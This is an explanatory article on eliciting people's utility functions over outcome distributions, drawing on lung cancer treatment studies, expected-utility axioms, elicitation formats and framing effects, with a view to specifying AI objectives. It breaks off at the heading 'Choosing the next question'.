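# Eliciting human utility functions over outcome distributions to specify and check AI objectives

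## What is a utility function over outcome distributions?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible result of an action, so that a person prefers the actions whose results have a higher number on average. Economists and doctors use utility functions to compare choices with uncertain results, and designers of AI systems need to make similar comparisons. For example, a system that allocates donor organs produces a range of results, which may come early or late and be good or disastrous, and its designers have to decide which ranges of results are better. They can rarely specify this from scratch, because the relative importance of competing goals is hard to state in advance. Instead, they can elicit a utility function by asking people structured questions and inferring the function from their answers. The designers can then give the system that function as its objective, or use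 it to check an objective the system already has.

### Two treatments for lung cancer

Doctors and their patients faced this problem in the 1970s when choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for operable lung cancer. *What Are My Chances Doctor?* (O'Brien, 1986) gives the figures. With the best surgical results, 33% of patients were alive after five years, against 21% after radiotherapy. But the operation itself killed about 10% of patients, and for about the first two years a larger share of the radiotherapy patients was alive.

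The five-year survival rate is one point on each survival curve. It counts a patient who dies on the operating table the same as one who dies a month short of five years, and a patient who lives six more years the same as one who lives twenty. Life expectancy includes every year but weights them all equally. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected that both measures ignore what patients prefer.

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) therefore interviewed patients with operable lung cancer to find out what years of life were worth to them, using 50-50 gambles in which the bad result was immediate death. Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues (1994), in *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients*, followed the same procedure with men successfully treated for testicular cancer. The interviewer assigns a utility of 100 to ten years in perfect health and 0 to immediate death, then offers a choice between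 five years for certain and a coin toss that gives either ten years or immediate death. The interviewer varies the certain number of years until the respondent finds the two options equally good. That length of life has a utility of 50, because the coin toss gives an even chance of 100 or 0. Two more coin tosses find the lengths with utilities of 25 and 75. The first is between immediate death and the length just found, and the second is between that length and ten years. The median answers for utilities of 25, 50 and 75 were 1.5, 4 and 6 years. Someone who valued every year equally would have answered 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

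The lung cancer patients were quite averse to risks of immediate death. When McNeil and colleagues combined these attitudes with the survival data, they found that radiotherapy was the better treatment for several of the patients.

Invented numbers show how the combination can reverse the choice.

| | Dies at once | Lives 1.6 years | Lives 2.5 years | Lives 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10% | 55% | 0% | 35% |
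| Radiotherapy | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Surgery has the higher five-year survival rate (35% to 20%) and the higher mean survival (4.38 years to 4.0). Suppose a patient's utility for x years is the square root of x/10, which gives 0.4 for 1.6 years, 0.5 for 2.5 years and 1 for ten. For this patient, surgery has an expected utility of 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.57, and radiotherapy has 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. This patient is more cautious than most. Stiggelbout and colleagues fitted curves of the form (x/10)^r and found a mean r of 0.74, whereas r is 0.5 for the square root and 1 for a person indifferent to risk. With an r of 0.74, surgery has the slightly higher expected utility, 0.492 to 0.487. So the better treatment can differ between patients even when the survival data are the same.

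The 1978 curves may not be reliable. In *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, Bursztajn and Hamm (1982) suspected that the words "dying immediately" made patients cautious, and that patients might have taken more risk if the bad outcome had been death in a week. They noted that McNeil's group later switched to gambles between a full life expectancy and death in a few months. There is also evidence that many patients do go by the five-year survival rate. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, a survey that asked respondents to choose between described treatments, more than half always chose the option with the highest chance of survival. They may care about five-year survival above all else, or they may have read it as shorthand for living longer, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they would trade long-term survival against early death.

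### Why utilities can be averaged

An outcome is anything a person may have preferences over, such as a length of life. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and the policy's outcome distribution is the set of results it may produce, with the probability of each. Lotteries and outcome distributions are the same kind of mathematical object, but an interviewer makes up a lottery, while an outcome distribution comes from what the policy does in the world. A feature is a number that summarises part of a distribution, such as the five-year survival rate, the mean delay or the probability of disaster. A utility function describes a person's preferences, whereas a reward function is the numerical signal that engineers train a learning system to accumulate. Turning a utility function into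 a reward function is a separate job.

The calculation above multiplied each utility by its probability and added up the products. The licence for doing so is a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Preferences and Utility*, derives it from six conditions on a person's preferences:

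- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A person who broke this rule would pay to go round in a circle of trades and end up poorer with the same thing.
- Monotonicity: a larger chance of the better outcome is better than a smaller one.
- Decomposability: only the final probabilities matter, and not whether chance decides in one stage or several.
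- Continuity: if a is better than b and b better than c, some lottery between a and c is exactly as good as b.
- Substitutability: replacing one outcome in a lottery with another that is no worse never makes the lottery worse.

If a person's preferences meet all six, there is a function u on outcomes such that the person ranks options by E[u(x)], the average of u(x) weighted by the probability of each outcome x.

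The proof also provides a way to elicit u in an interview. For any outcome x, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p, called the indifference point, serves as u(x). Substitutability lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery, and decomposability lets us collapse the stages into one. The resulting lottery gives the best outcome with probability p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where pᵢ is the original lottery's probability of xᵢ. This sum is E[u(x)]. By monotonicity, the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome.

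Setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 was arbitrary. Any function a·u(x) + b with a positive a ranks all lotteries in the same order, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank temperatures the same way. A person's preferences therefore determine the shape of the curve but leave its scale and zero point open. An outcome with utility 0.6 is not "twice as good" as one with 0.3, because a different zero point would change the ratio. The theorem also gives no way to compare one person's 0.6 with another's, which matters when combining the answers of several experts.

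### Two readings of "utility over distributions"

The phrase "utility function over outcome distributions" has two meanings. In the first, used by McNeil and colleagues, the function assigns a utility to each single outcome, and distributions are ranked by their expected utility. In the second, a person scores the distribution itself by its features. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use this second meaning in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, a study of heart transplant allocation. The stakeholder judges an outcome profile, which is a list of figures for what a policy achieves across the whole system, and the utility is a weighted sum of those figures.

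Scoring a distribution by its summary features often gives the same result as averaging a utility over single outcomes. The five-year survival rate is the expectation of a crude utility that assigns 1 to anyone who survives five years and 0 to everyone else. A weighted sum of mean delay and probability of disaster is the expectation of a utility that subtracts an amount proportional to each outcome's delay, and a further fixed amount if the outcome is a disaster. The two methods agree as long as every feature is an average over single outcomes and the score is a weighted sum of those features. They differ when the score includes a median, a worst case, the size of a gap between groups, or a ceiling on some risk.

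Suppose an expert assigns a utility of 1 to success after one year, 0.8 to success after five years and 0 to disaster. A fast policy has a 95% chance of success after one year and a 5% chance of disaster. A slow policy has a 99% chance of success after five years and a 1% chance of disaster. The fast policy ranks first because its expected utility is 0.95, compared with 0.792 for the slow policy.

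A second expert scores the distributions directly. She starts from 100, subtracts 4 points for each year of mean delay among the successes, and subtracts another 30 if the probability of disaster exceeds 2%. The fast policy gets 100 − 4 − 30 = 66 and the slow one gets 100 − 20 = 80, so she ranks the slow policy first.

Giving disaster a utility of −4 would reverse the first expert's ranking of this pair, but no value for disaster reproduces the ceiling in general, because each percentage point of risk lowers expected utility by the same amount. If engineers cut the fast policy's risk from 5% to 3%, the first expert's figure rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and the second expert's stays at 66. A further cut to 2% raises the first figure to 0.98 and the second to 96.

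The best-known example of real people giving such answers is the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais presented in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function on amounts of money fits both choices. The first requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $2.5 million plus 1% of the utility of nothing, and the second requires the reverse. A score on the whole distribution can fit both, for instance the mean payout plus a bonus of $200,000 when the result is certain.

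Defenders of the theorem reply that such a person is making a mistake, because the two options differ in exactly the same way in both pairs. The pairs themselves differ only in an 89% share that both options in a pair have in common. On this view, an interviewer should show the respondent the conflict and let her revise her answers. Alternatively, certainty may be worth something in itself, in which case it belongs in the utility. Some of these answers may instead come from probability weighting, the tendency to treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. It would be rash to build a ceiling or a certainty bonus into a system's objective before finding out which of these explains the expert's answers.

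### Decisions, courses of events and policies

An interviewer also has to choose what to ask about. The questions can be about individual decisions, such as whether a heart should go to patient A or patient B. They can be about single courses of events, such as one patient waiting eight months and then living for eleven years. The 1978 gambles were of this type, but they described only the length of life. Or the questions can be about a policy's overall results, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list in exchange for somewhat worse survival after transplantation.

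Most work on organ allocation has elicited preferences about decisions or patient attributes. The United States now allocates lungs through continuous distribution, a framework that ranks candidates by a weighted sum of their attributes, and its designers set the weights by asking stakeholders to compare those attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, a distinction that Dickerson and Sandholm drew in 2015 for optimizing kidney exchange. A respondent who chooses between patient A and patient B is designing part of the mechanism, and her answer mixes what she wants with what she believes the choice will bring about. If she favours the younger patient, she may want more years of life per organ, or she may think that the young have a stronger claim, and we cannot tell which from her answer alone. It takes a simulation to estimate how a general rule favouring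 the young would affect deaths on the waiting list, because nobody can work that out by looking at two patients.

Decision-level answers also leave the optimizer without an objective, because they describe how to rank candidates but not how to judge the ranking rule as a whole. Preferences over outcomes provide an objective, and they remain useful when circumstances change. Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical outcome profiles that don't have to be achievable under any current policy, so the same utility function can rank new policies if the donor supply or clinical practice changes.

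This argument seems right about what an optimizer needs, but it assumes that people have reasonably firm preferences about aggregate figures, which is less obvious. A surgeon sees patients one at a time and may never have had to say what two percentage points of waiting-list mortality are worth.

Bursztajn and Hamm raised a deeper objection to the lung cancer interviews, which is that people may care how a result comes about as well as what it is. A patient may want universal religious or philosophical rules to govern the decision. For example, a patient with a rule against suicide may refuse any gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death, and the interviewer would wrongly record that refusal as extreme caution about risk. Another patient may think it good to die quickly and with the dignity that people often attribute to death in an operation, but can't express this when only length of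 life varies.

Describing outcomes more fully can answer part of this objection. O'Brien reports a later study by McNeil and colleagues on cancer of the larynx, in which surgery offered 60% survival at three years but with the loss of normal speech, and radiotherapy offered 30 to 40% with the voice intact. A fifth of the healthy volunteers chose radiotherapy. Once speech was part of the outcome, the method could measure how much people valued it. Outcomes could also include how a patient dies and how many patients a policy passes over after promising them an organ.

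A rule that someone holds absolutely is harder to accommodate. The continuity condition requires that some small enough chance of the worst outcome be acceptable in exchange for a better result, and a person who will not break a promise at any odds violates it. Designers can respect such a rule by limiting which policies the system may consider, but they have to ask about it separately because comparisons of outcomes alone will not reveal it.

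## What questions are experts asked?

An interviewer can ask an expert for a probability, an amount, a rating or a choice, and each kind of answer requires a different method to derive a utility. Some methods are quick but assume that the expert handles probabilities correctly, while others avoid that assumption but require harder questions.

### Gambles against a sure outcome

The expert in the earlier example gave success after one year a utility of 1 and disaster a utility of 0. Suppose the project is a new drug, success means it reaches patients, and disaster means it harms many of them. The interviewer wants to know her utility for success after five years.

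In the probability-equivalent method, also known as the standard gamble, the interviewer looks for the indifference point directly by holding the outcomes fixed and varying the probability. The expert chooses between success after five years for certain and a gamble that gives success after one year with probability p and disaster otherwise. She takes the gamble at p = 0.95 and refuses it at p = 0.6. If she is indifferent at p = 0.8, her utility for success after five years is also 0.8.

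The certainty-equivalent method holds the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome, as the cancer interviews did with their coin tosses. The interviewer offers an 80% chance of success after one year and a 20% chance of disaster, and asks how long a wait for certain success would be just as good. A consistent expert will answer five years. If the gamble is 50-50, she might answer twelve years, so success after twelve years has a utility of 0.5.

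In practice the two methods often disagree. Bursztajn and Hamm warned that different ways of assessing utility can give inconsistent results even in a single clinical context. Two likely causes are a disproportionate preference for certainty, as in the Allais paradox, and probability weighting. Both methods calculate utility directly from the stated probability, so either bias distorts the result.

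### Tradeoffs between two gambles

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a format in which the probability cancels out. In their experiment on length of life, respondents imagined having symptoms of one of two diseases, without knowing which, and having to choose an operation immediately. After the operation, they would live in normal health for the number of years shown and then die.

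| | If it is disease 1 | If it is disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

The respondent states the value of Y that makes the operations equally good. The new operation gives her three fewer years if she has disease 1, so Y must exceed 6 by enough to make up for that. Suppose she answers 11. The interviewer replaces the 6 with 11 and asks again, and she answers 17.

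Let p be the probability of disease 2. Her first answer means that

p·u(11) + (1 − p)·u(2) = p·u(6) + (1 − p)·u(5),

which rearranges to

p·[u(11) − u(6)] = (1 − p)·[u(5) − u(2)].

Her second answer gives, in the same way,

p·[u(17) − u(11)] = (1 − p)·[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(17) − u(11) = u(11) − u(6). Going from 11 years to 17 is worth as much to her as going from 6 to 11. If her answers to two more questions are 23 and 31, the interviewer can assign utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to 6, 11, 17, 23 and 31 years.

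The interviewer doesn't need to know p. It only has to be above zero and stay the same from question to question, so the respondent can think of it as "probably" or use her own guess. The result also holds if she replaces p with a distorted weight, because the weight cancels just as p did. Wakker and Deneffe proved this for the leading theories of probability weighting, provided the outcomes keep the same order in every gamble. This is why the years under disease 1 (2 and 5) are both below the years under disease 2.

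The respondents were 54 economics doctoral students, psychology undergraduates and medical residents. Those who asked about the odds were told only that about 66% of older people with these symptoms had disease 1, and that the share among the young was probably lower. The respondents then answered certainty-equivalent questions over the same range of years, and 20 of them also answered probability-equivalent questions. The analysis covers 41 people. It excludes nine who could not answer, left gaps or gave answers that made no sense (such as preferring fewer years), and four who could not complete the chain because no lifespan was long enough.

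| | Utility 0.25 | Utility 0.5 | Utility 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff method (mean years) | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Certainty equivalent (mean years) | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Probability equivalent of each person's tradeoff years (mean) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

If respondents had followed expected utility, the two rows of years would match and the bottom row would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The gaps were statistically significant, and the largest would change what an AI system chooses. A system whose objective used the probability-equivalent figure would keep a certain 11.3 years rather than take an even chance of 31.5 years or 6. With the tradeoff figure, it would give up the 11.3 years for any gamble between 31.5 and 6 years that had more than a 25% chance of 31.5.

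For the experiment on money, Wakker and Deneffe questioned 42 finance researchers and economics students and analysed the answers of 36. The return on a foreign investment depended on which of two candidates won an election. If candidate 1 won, the common investment paid 80,000 (in marks or guilders) and the new one paid 10,000. Under candidate 2, the amounts started at 100,000, and the researchers' average answers were 215,000, 345,000, 503,000 and 709,000. The students asked for more at every step and ended at 1,133,000. After rescaling, the certainty-equivalent answers did not differ significantly from the tradeoff answers. The probability-equivalent answers were again too high, at 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79.

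The tradeoff curves for money and for years had about the same shape, whereas the other two methods showed more caution about years than about money. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that people value extra years much as they value extra money, and that the additional caution comes from how they react to certainty and to probabilities. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it, because the tradeoff questions always came first and supplied the numbers for the rest, the stakes were imaginary, and the samples were so small that a moderate difference in shape could go unnoticed. Because the tradeoff questions are chained, a careless early answer also shifts every later one.

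### Several features at once

The questions so far put single outcomes on a scale. When an expert judges a policy by several features, swing weighting is a quick way for the interviewer to find out how much each feature counts. Suppose the possible policies for allocating hearts differ in three ways: deaths on the waiting list range from 12% to 8%, one-year survival after transplantation from 88% to 92%, and the mean wait from ten months to six.

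The interviewer describes a policy with all three features at their worst and asks which one the expert would move to its best value first. She chooses waiting-list deaths, so that swing from worst to best gets 100 points. She then rates the other two swings against it, giving 60 points to survival and 40 to the wait. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a policy with 9% deaths, 89% survival and a six-month wait scores 0.75, 0.25 and 1 on the three features, so its utility is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65.

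These weights depend on the ranges. If the best achievable figure for waiting-list deaths were 10%, the same expert should give that swing only 50 points. An interviewer can't calculate a weight from the statement that deaths are "more important than waiting" alone.

Experts can also give ratings without much thought. Wakker and Deneffe object to direct rating in general because nothing guarantees that the numbers are utilities rather than a distorted version of them. An interviewer can test the ratings by turning them into a choice. If survival is worth 60 points and deaths 100, then raising survival from 88% to 92% should be exactly as good as cutting deaths from 12% to 9.6%. An expert who clearly prefers one has to revise her points.

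In pairwise comparison, experts only choose between two options, which can be outcome profiles like those in the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues. If we leave out waiting time to keep the arithmetic short, deaths have weight w and survival has weight 1 − w. Profile A has 9% deaths and 89% survival, and profile B has 10% deaths and 91% survival. A scores 0.75w + 0.25(1 − w) and B scores 0.5w + 0.75(1 − w), so an expert who chooses A has a w above 0.67. If she then prefers 11% deaths with 91% survival to 10% deaths with 88% survival, her w is below 0.75.

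Each choice rules out only part of the range, so this format needs more questions than swing weighting. It also relies heavily on informative pairs, which an algorithm should pick. The choices are closer to what experts do at work. Transplant committees, for example, compare proposals rather than assign points.

### Arranging a whole distribution

*The Distribution Builder* (Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe, 2000) lets the respondent design the distribution herself. The screen shows a column of retirement incomes, as percentages of income just before retirement, and 64 small human figures. One figure represents the respondent, but she cannot know which. She drags the figures into rows until she would be happy for the pattern to apply to her own retirement. In one version, the figures then vanish one at a time until only hers is left, which shows her what it means to draw one outcome from a distribution.

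A budget keeps her from putting all the figures in the top row. In the original example, she can afford to place all 64 figures at 65%, which corresponds to a risk-free investment. If she moves four of them down to 35%, she can move twelve up to 200% with a little of the budget left.

The budget also reveals her utility function. Each figure has a price per unit of income, and the prices are higher for the figures in the lower rows, because in real markets it costs more to secure income in bad times than in good. Suppose a figure with a price of 4 ends up at 50% and a figure with a price of 1 ends up at 100%. A small rise for the first costs four times as much as the same rise for the second. If the respondent is content with her arrangement, the rise must also be worth four times as much to her at 50%, or she would have moved money from one figure to the other. In general the slope of the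 utility function at each figure's row is proportional to that figure's price:

u′(xᵢ) = K·sᵢ,

where xᵢ is the row, sᵢ the price and K a constant. If her slope has the form x^(−a), a common assumption in finance, then (1/2)^(−a) = 4 and a is 2. A larger a means more aversion to risk.

Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008), in *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, tried a version with 100 markers on 152 Americans who had been saving for retirement for 5 to 30 years. Across all the retirement distributions they collected, the median a was 6.1, which makes the utility curve almost 70 times as steep at 50% of the old income as at 100%. This form of curve fitted most arrangements well. The estimates also modestly predicted which of seven ready-made distributions a person would choose, even a year earlier or later. Together with age, income and other measures, they explained between 11%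 and 32% of the variation. Risk estimates from two arrangements by the same person had a correlation of 0.70 within one session and 0.43 over a year.

The display influenced the answers. Goldstein and colleagues told participants that 75% was a typical goal and highlighted that row. It was also the income participants could have without risk. That row was the most popular in 55% of the arrangements. In a related experiment, the risk-free income was 60% while the recommended goal stayed at 75%, and the combined distribution had peaks at both 60% and 75%. Highlighting a target can therefore add a bump to a respondent's utility function.

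Still, there is a good reason to ask about results directly. Goldstein and colleagues cite work by Benartzi and Thaler, who showed savers the retirement incomes their own investment choices would likely produce. Only 20% preferred these to the distribution produced by the median saver's choices. People who choose means often don't foresee the ends, which is also a reason to ask transplant experts about outcomes. But the Distribution Builder takes its prices from financial markets, and no market sets a price for a lower probability of disaster or a year's less delay. Someone would have to set those exchange rates before an expert could use the tool for such outcomes.

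### Choosing between ready-made distributions

A stated-choice survey needs no budget because the researchers supply the distributions. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in the United Kingdom, recruited to match the population by age, sex and party. Respondents rated the life satisfaction of five imaginary people from 0 to 10. These ranged from someone who loves her job, family and sport to someone too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

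In the medical questions, respondents chose for themselves between one of these lives for certain and a gamble between a better and a worse one. In the policy questions, they chose for a population between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. Respondents were told that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

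Respondents accepted or refused a series of gambles and did not have to name an indifference point. The survey began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life and, after each refusal, lowered it to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to one in a million. If a respondent refused at 1 in 2 and accepted at 1 in 5, Cooper and colleagues placed her indifference point at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, a 0.32 chance of the worse life. With utilities of 0 for the worse life and 1 for the better, the sure life then has a utility of 0.68, so the possible loss counts about 2.2 times as much as the possible gain. This was the median answer to the medical questions. In the policy questions that did not involve death, the median respondent refused at 1 in 5 and accepted at 1 in 10, which gives the sure life a utility of 0.86 and makes the loss count about six times as much as the gain.

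When the questions about death are left out, 79% of respondents were averse to risk for themselves, 87% were averse to inequality in society, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to their own risk. Political views made no measurable difference. Giving everyone a 5.69 would be better than the actual British distribution, whose mean is 7.45, according to half of the respondents' utility curves. The 1.76 gap depends heavily on how people treat tiny probabilities, and it shrank to 0.74 or less when Cooper and colleagues applied a standard correction.

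They took more care than most to find out whether people understood the questions. They first watched 20 people take the survey on video calls, and the unsupervised respondents later showed similar risk tolerance and completion rates. They inserted attention checks and asked anyone who rated a better life below a worse one to revise or explain. Four extra gambles, between combinations of lives not asked about before, tested whether a single utility curve could account for each person's choices. The curve was fitted with a model in which the probability of accepting a gamble is

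1 / (1 + exp(−σ·(U_gamble − U_sure))),

where a larger σ means more consistent choices. By the usual standard the fit was good for 53% of respondents. About 83% completed every gamble. Some of the others said that they lacked context, disliked deciding for other people or found the questions about death upsetting.

A good fit shows that a person answered consistently, but the wording could still have influenced the answers. The medical questions always came before the policy questions and differed from them in their story as well as in who was at risk. The order and the story may explain some of the additional aversion to inequality.

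### When the description changes the answer

There is strong evidence that the way outcomes are described affects people's choices. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Different groups saw the same results in different forms. In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying. *puzzle surgery or radiation*, a brief retelling on the Statistics.com site, reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read that one-month survival was 90%, compared with 50% when they read that 10% of patients died in the first month. These percentages are secondhand,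 but their direction agrees with the original paper.

More respondents also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. These two effects are easier to defend, because a physician who learns that treatment A is surgery can draw on what she knows about operations, and life expectancy summarizes the survival curve differently. But "90% survive" and "10% die" contain the same information. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe such reversals as violations of invariance, the principle that redescribing a problem should not change the preference. A utility function cannot represent a preference that depends on the description. An interviewer who uses only one wording will still get a utility function, with no sign that the other wording would have produced a different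 one.

The effect has held up in hypothetical choices. *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a systematic review of 40 experiments, found that people chose surgery about one and a half times as often when outcomes were described in terms of survival (relative risk 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). *Numbers do not add up* (2021) points out that this reverses the classic framing effect, in which people avoid risk when outcomes are described as gains and accept it when they are described as losses. Surgery carries the greater risk of immediate death, yet the positive wording makes people more likely to choose it. The proposed explanation is that the wording changes how serious the risk of the operation seems.

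Framing may affect real decisions less than hypothetical ones. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting followed 100 decisions about additional therapy for breast cancer and found no significant link between the framing of the outcomes and the treatment chosen. However, the physicians tended to frame outcomes similarly, so there was little variation with which to detect an effect. Elicitation interviews are also more like the hypothetical experiments than like a medical consultation.

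An interviewer can address this in several ways, but there is little evidence that they work. The simplest is to state survival and death side by side, which makes different experts' answers comparable, though the combined wording may not be neutral. The Distribution Builder and the life-satisfaction survey both use pictures of 64 or 100 people to replace percentages with counts. Cooper and colleagues also gave everyday comparisons, such as the 1 in 100 chance that a British adult aged 20 to 49 dies within ten years. Neither project asked the same questions without the pictures, so their results don't show how much the pictures helped.

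Splitting the sample is better supported, at least as a way to detect a problem. Cooper and colleagues gave some respondents gambles between described lives and others gambles between numerical satisfaction scores, and found no systematic difference in risk tolerance or model fit. An interviewer can similarly give some experts the survival wording and others the death wording. If the two groups' utilities differ, she at least knows how large the effect is. With only a few experts, she can give each one both versions, some time apart, and ask about any disagreement between the answers.

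Wakker and Deneffe recommend a further check on the tradeoff method. After completing the chain, the interviewer changes the years under disease 1, say from 2 and 5 to 0 and whatever number reproduces the first step from 6 years to 11. The new pair should then reproduce every later step. If it doesn't, the respondent sees the conflict and decides which answer to change. Wakker and Deneffe cite research in which clients found elicitation more acceptable when they heard about their inconsistencies and could revise their answers, but this doesn't show that the revised answers were more accurate. The check catches slips and violations of expected utility, but because it uses the same wording throughout, it would miss a framing effect present in every question.

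### Choosing a format

| Format | Burden on the respondent | What the analyst has to assume | What it reveals about timing and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalent | One probability for each outcome | Expected utility and no probability weighting | The risk she would run to avoid a delay |
| Certainty equivalent | One amount or date for each gamble | The same, and outcomes that vary smoothly | The delay she would accept to avoid a risk |
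| Tradeoff method | A chain of comparisons between two gambles | The same weight on the uncertain event throughout, and a wide enough range of outcomes | How much worse each further delay is, without distortion from probability weighting |
| Swing weighting | One rating for each feature | Features add up, and each rises in value evenly across its range | How mean delay trades against probability of disaster |
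| Pairwise comparison | Many short choices | A formula for the utility and a model of mistakes | Tradeoffs among whatever features the profiles show |
| Distribution Builder | Training, then one long task | Expected utility, no probability weighting and realistic prices | Attitude to risk across the whole range, and timing only if the rows are dates |
| Choices between distributions | A dozen or so demanding choices | Respondents understand the distributions | Attitude to spread and to rare bad outcomes |

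All of these methods place a moderate burden on respondents. Wakker and Deneffe's sessions took about 20 minutes, and the life-satisfaction survey took 23 minutes on average. The methods' assumptions are a better basis for choosing between them. The probability-equivalent method suits outcomes that come in distinct kinds, such as a disaster or a lost voice, because it needs no scale of intermediate amounts. The tradeoff method is safer for outcomes that vary smoothly, such as dates.

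Questions about timing need particular care because a single answer can mix an expert's attitude to delay with her attitude to risk. The drug expert's utility of 0.8 for success after five years means that she would accept a 20% risk of disaster to succeed four years sooner. She may refuse a larger risk because she is patient or because she is afraid of gambles, and her answer doesn't distinguish the two. A chain of tradeoffs over dates helps by showing whether waiting from year five to year nine is as bad as waiting from year one to year five, before she is asked about disaster.

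## How can a few dozen answers determine a utility function?

A few dozen answers can determine a utility function only if the analyst already assumes a lot about its shape. Suppose each profile has 20 features, each either good or bad, and the analyst assumes only that improving a feature never makes a profile worse. There are 184,756 profiles with exactly ten good features. None of them matches or beats another on every feature, so an expert could approve of any subset of them and reject the rest without violating the assumption. A pairwise comparison has three possible answers (the first, the second or a tie), so Q answers can distinguish at most 3^Q subsets. There are 2^184,756 subsets, so finding the expert's own could take more than 116,000 questions.

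Choosing a policy doesn't require the whole function, but the number of questions can still grow exponentially with the number of features. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for the problem of finding the profile with the highest total utility for two people. In their proof, each person approves of some of the half-good profiles, and the best profile is one that both approve of. Finding it means checking whether two very long lists share an entry, and any procedure for this must communicate an amount of information proportional to the lists' length. The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, and real experts are unlikely to have such erratic preferences, but analysts still need a further assumption to rule those preferences out.

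### Additive and linear utility

The usual assumption is that features contribute separately. A utility is additive if it is a sum of one function per feature, u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + u_d(x_d), where d is the number of features. It is linear if each of those functions is a straight line:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d,

where each xᵢ runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With six features, only five numbers are unknown, because the last weight is whatever the others leave over.

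The condition that justifies the additive form depends on whether the profiles are certain. When they are certain and have at least three features, the expert's preferences over any group of features must not depend on the levels of the others. When they are uncertain, she must care only about each feature's own probabilities, not about which values occur together. Linearity also requires equal steps along a feature's range to be worth the same amount.

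The conditions fail when one feature changes the value of another. Suppose an expert cares about total years of life gained, and the two features are the number of transplants and the years gained per transplant. Going from 3,000 to 4,000 transplants adds 5,000 years if each transplant gives five years and 10,000 if each gives ten. An even chance of 4,000 transplants at ten years or 3,000 at five gives 27,500 years on average. An even chance of 4,000 at five or 3,000 at ten gives 25,000. Each feature has the same probabilities in both lotteries, so an additive utility ranks them equally, but this expert prefers the first. Using total years gained as a single feature solves the problem here. An analyst can ask an expert to compare two such lotteries before assuming that her utility is additive.

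### How each answer cuts the set of weights

If an expert's utility is linear with weights w, preferring profile x to profile y means that w·(x − y) > 0, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each answer therefore splits the possible weights along a straight boundary and rules out those on one side.

The heart policies in the previous section had three features: waiting-list deaths (12% to 8%), one-year survival (88% to 92%) and the mean wait (ten months to six). Suppose the expert's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the analyst doesn't know this. The possible weights form a triangle, with all the weight on one feature at each corner. The analyst asks three questions.

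| Option A (deaths, survival, wait) | Option B (deaths, survival, wait) | Choice | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 88%, 8 months | 12%, 92%, 8 months | A | w₁ > w₂ |
| 10%, 92%, 10 months | 10%, 88%, 6 months | A | w₂ > w₃ |
| 9%, 89%, 10 months | 11%, 92%, 7 months | B | w₁ < 0.6 |

In the third question, A is better by 0.5 on deaths and worse by 0.75 on both other features. Choosing B means 0.5w₁ < 0.75(w₂ + w₃), which is the same as w₁ < 0.6.

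The weights that remain form a four-sided region with corners at (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). It covers about 9% of the original triangle, and its midpoint is roughly (0.50, 0.35, 0.15). The midpoint is already close to the true weights, but the analyst can't know this. The farthest corner is about 0.25 from the midpoint, so she can guarantee only that her estimate is within about 0.25 of the truth.

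The second question's boundary split the remaining half of the triangle into one third and two thirds, and the expert's answer happened to leave the smaller part. The other answer would have removed only a third of what remained. A boundary through the middle removes about half the set whichever option the expert chooses.

### Choosing the next question

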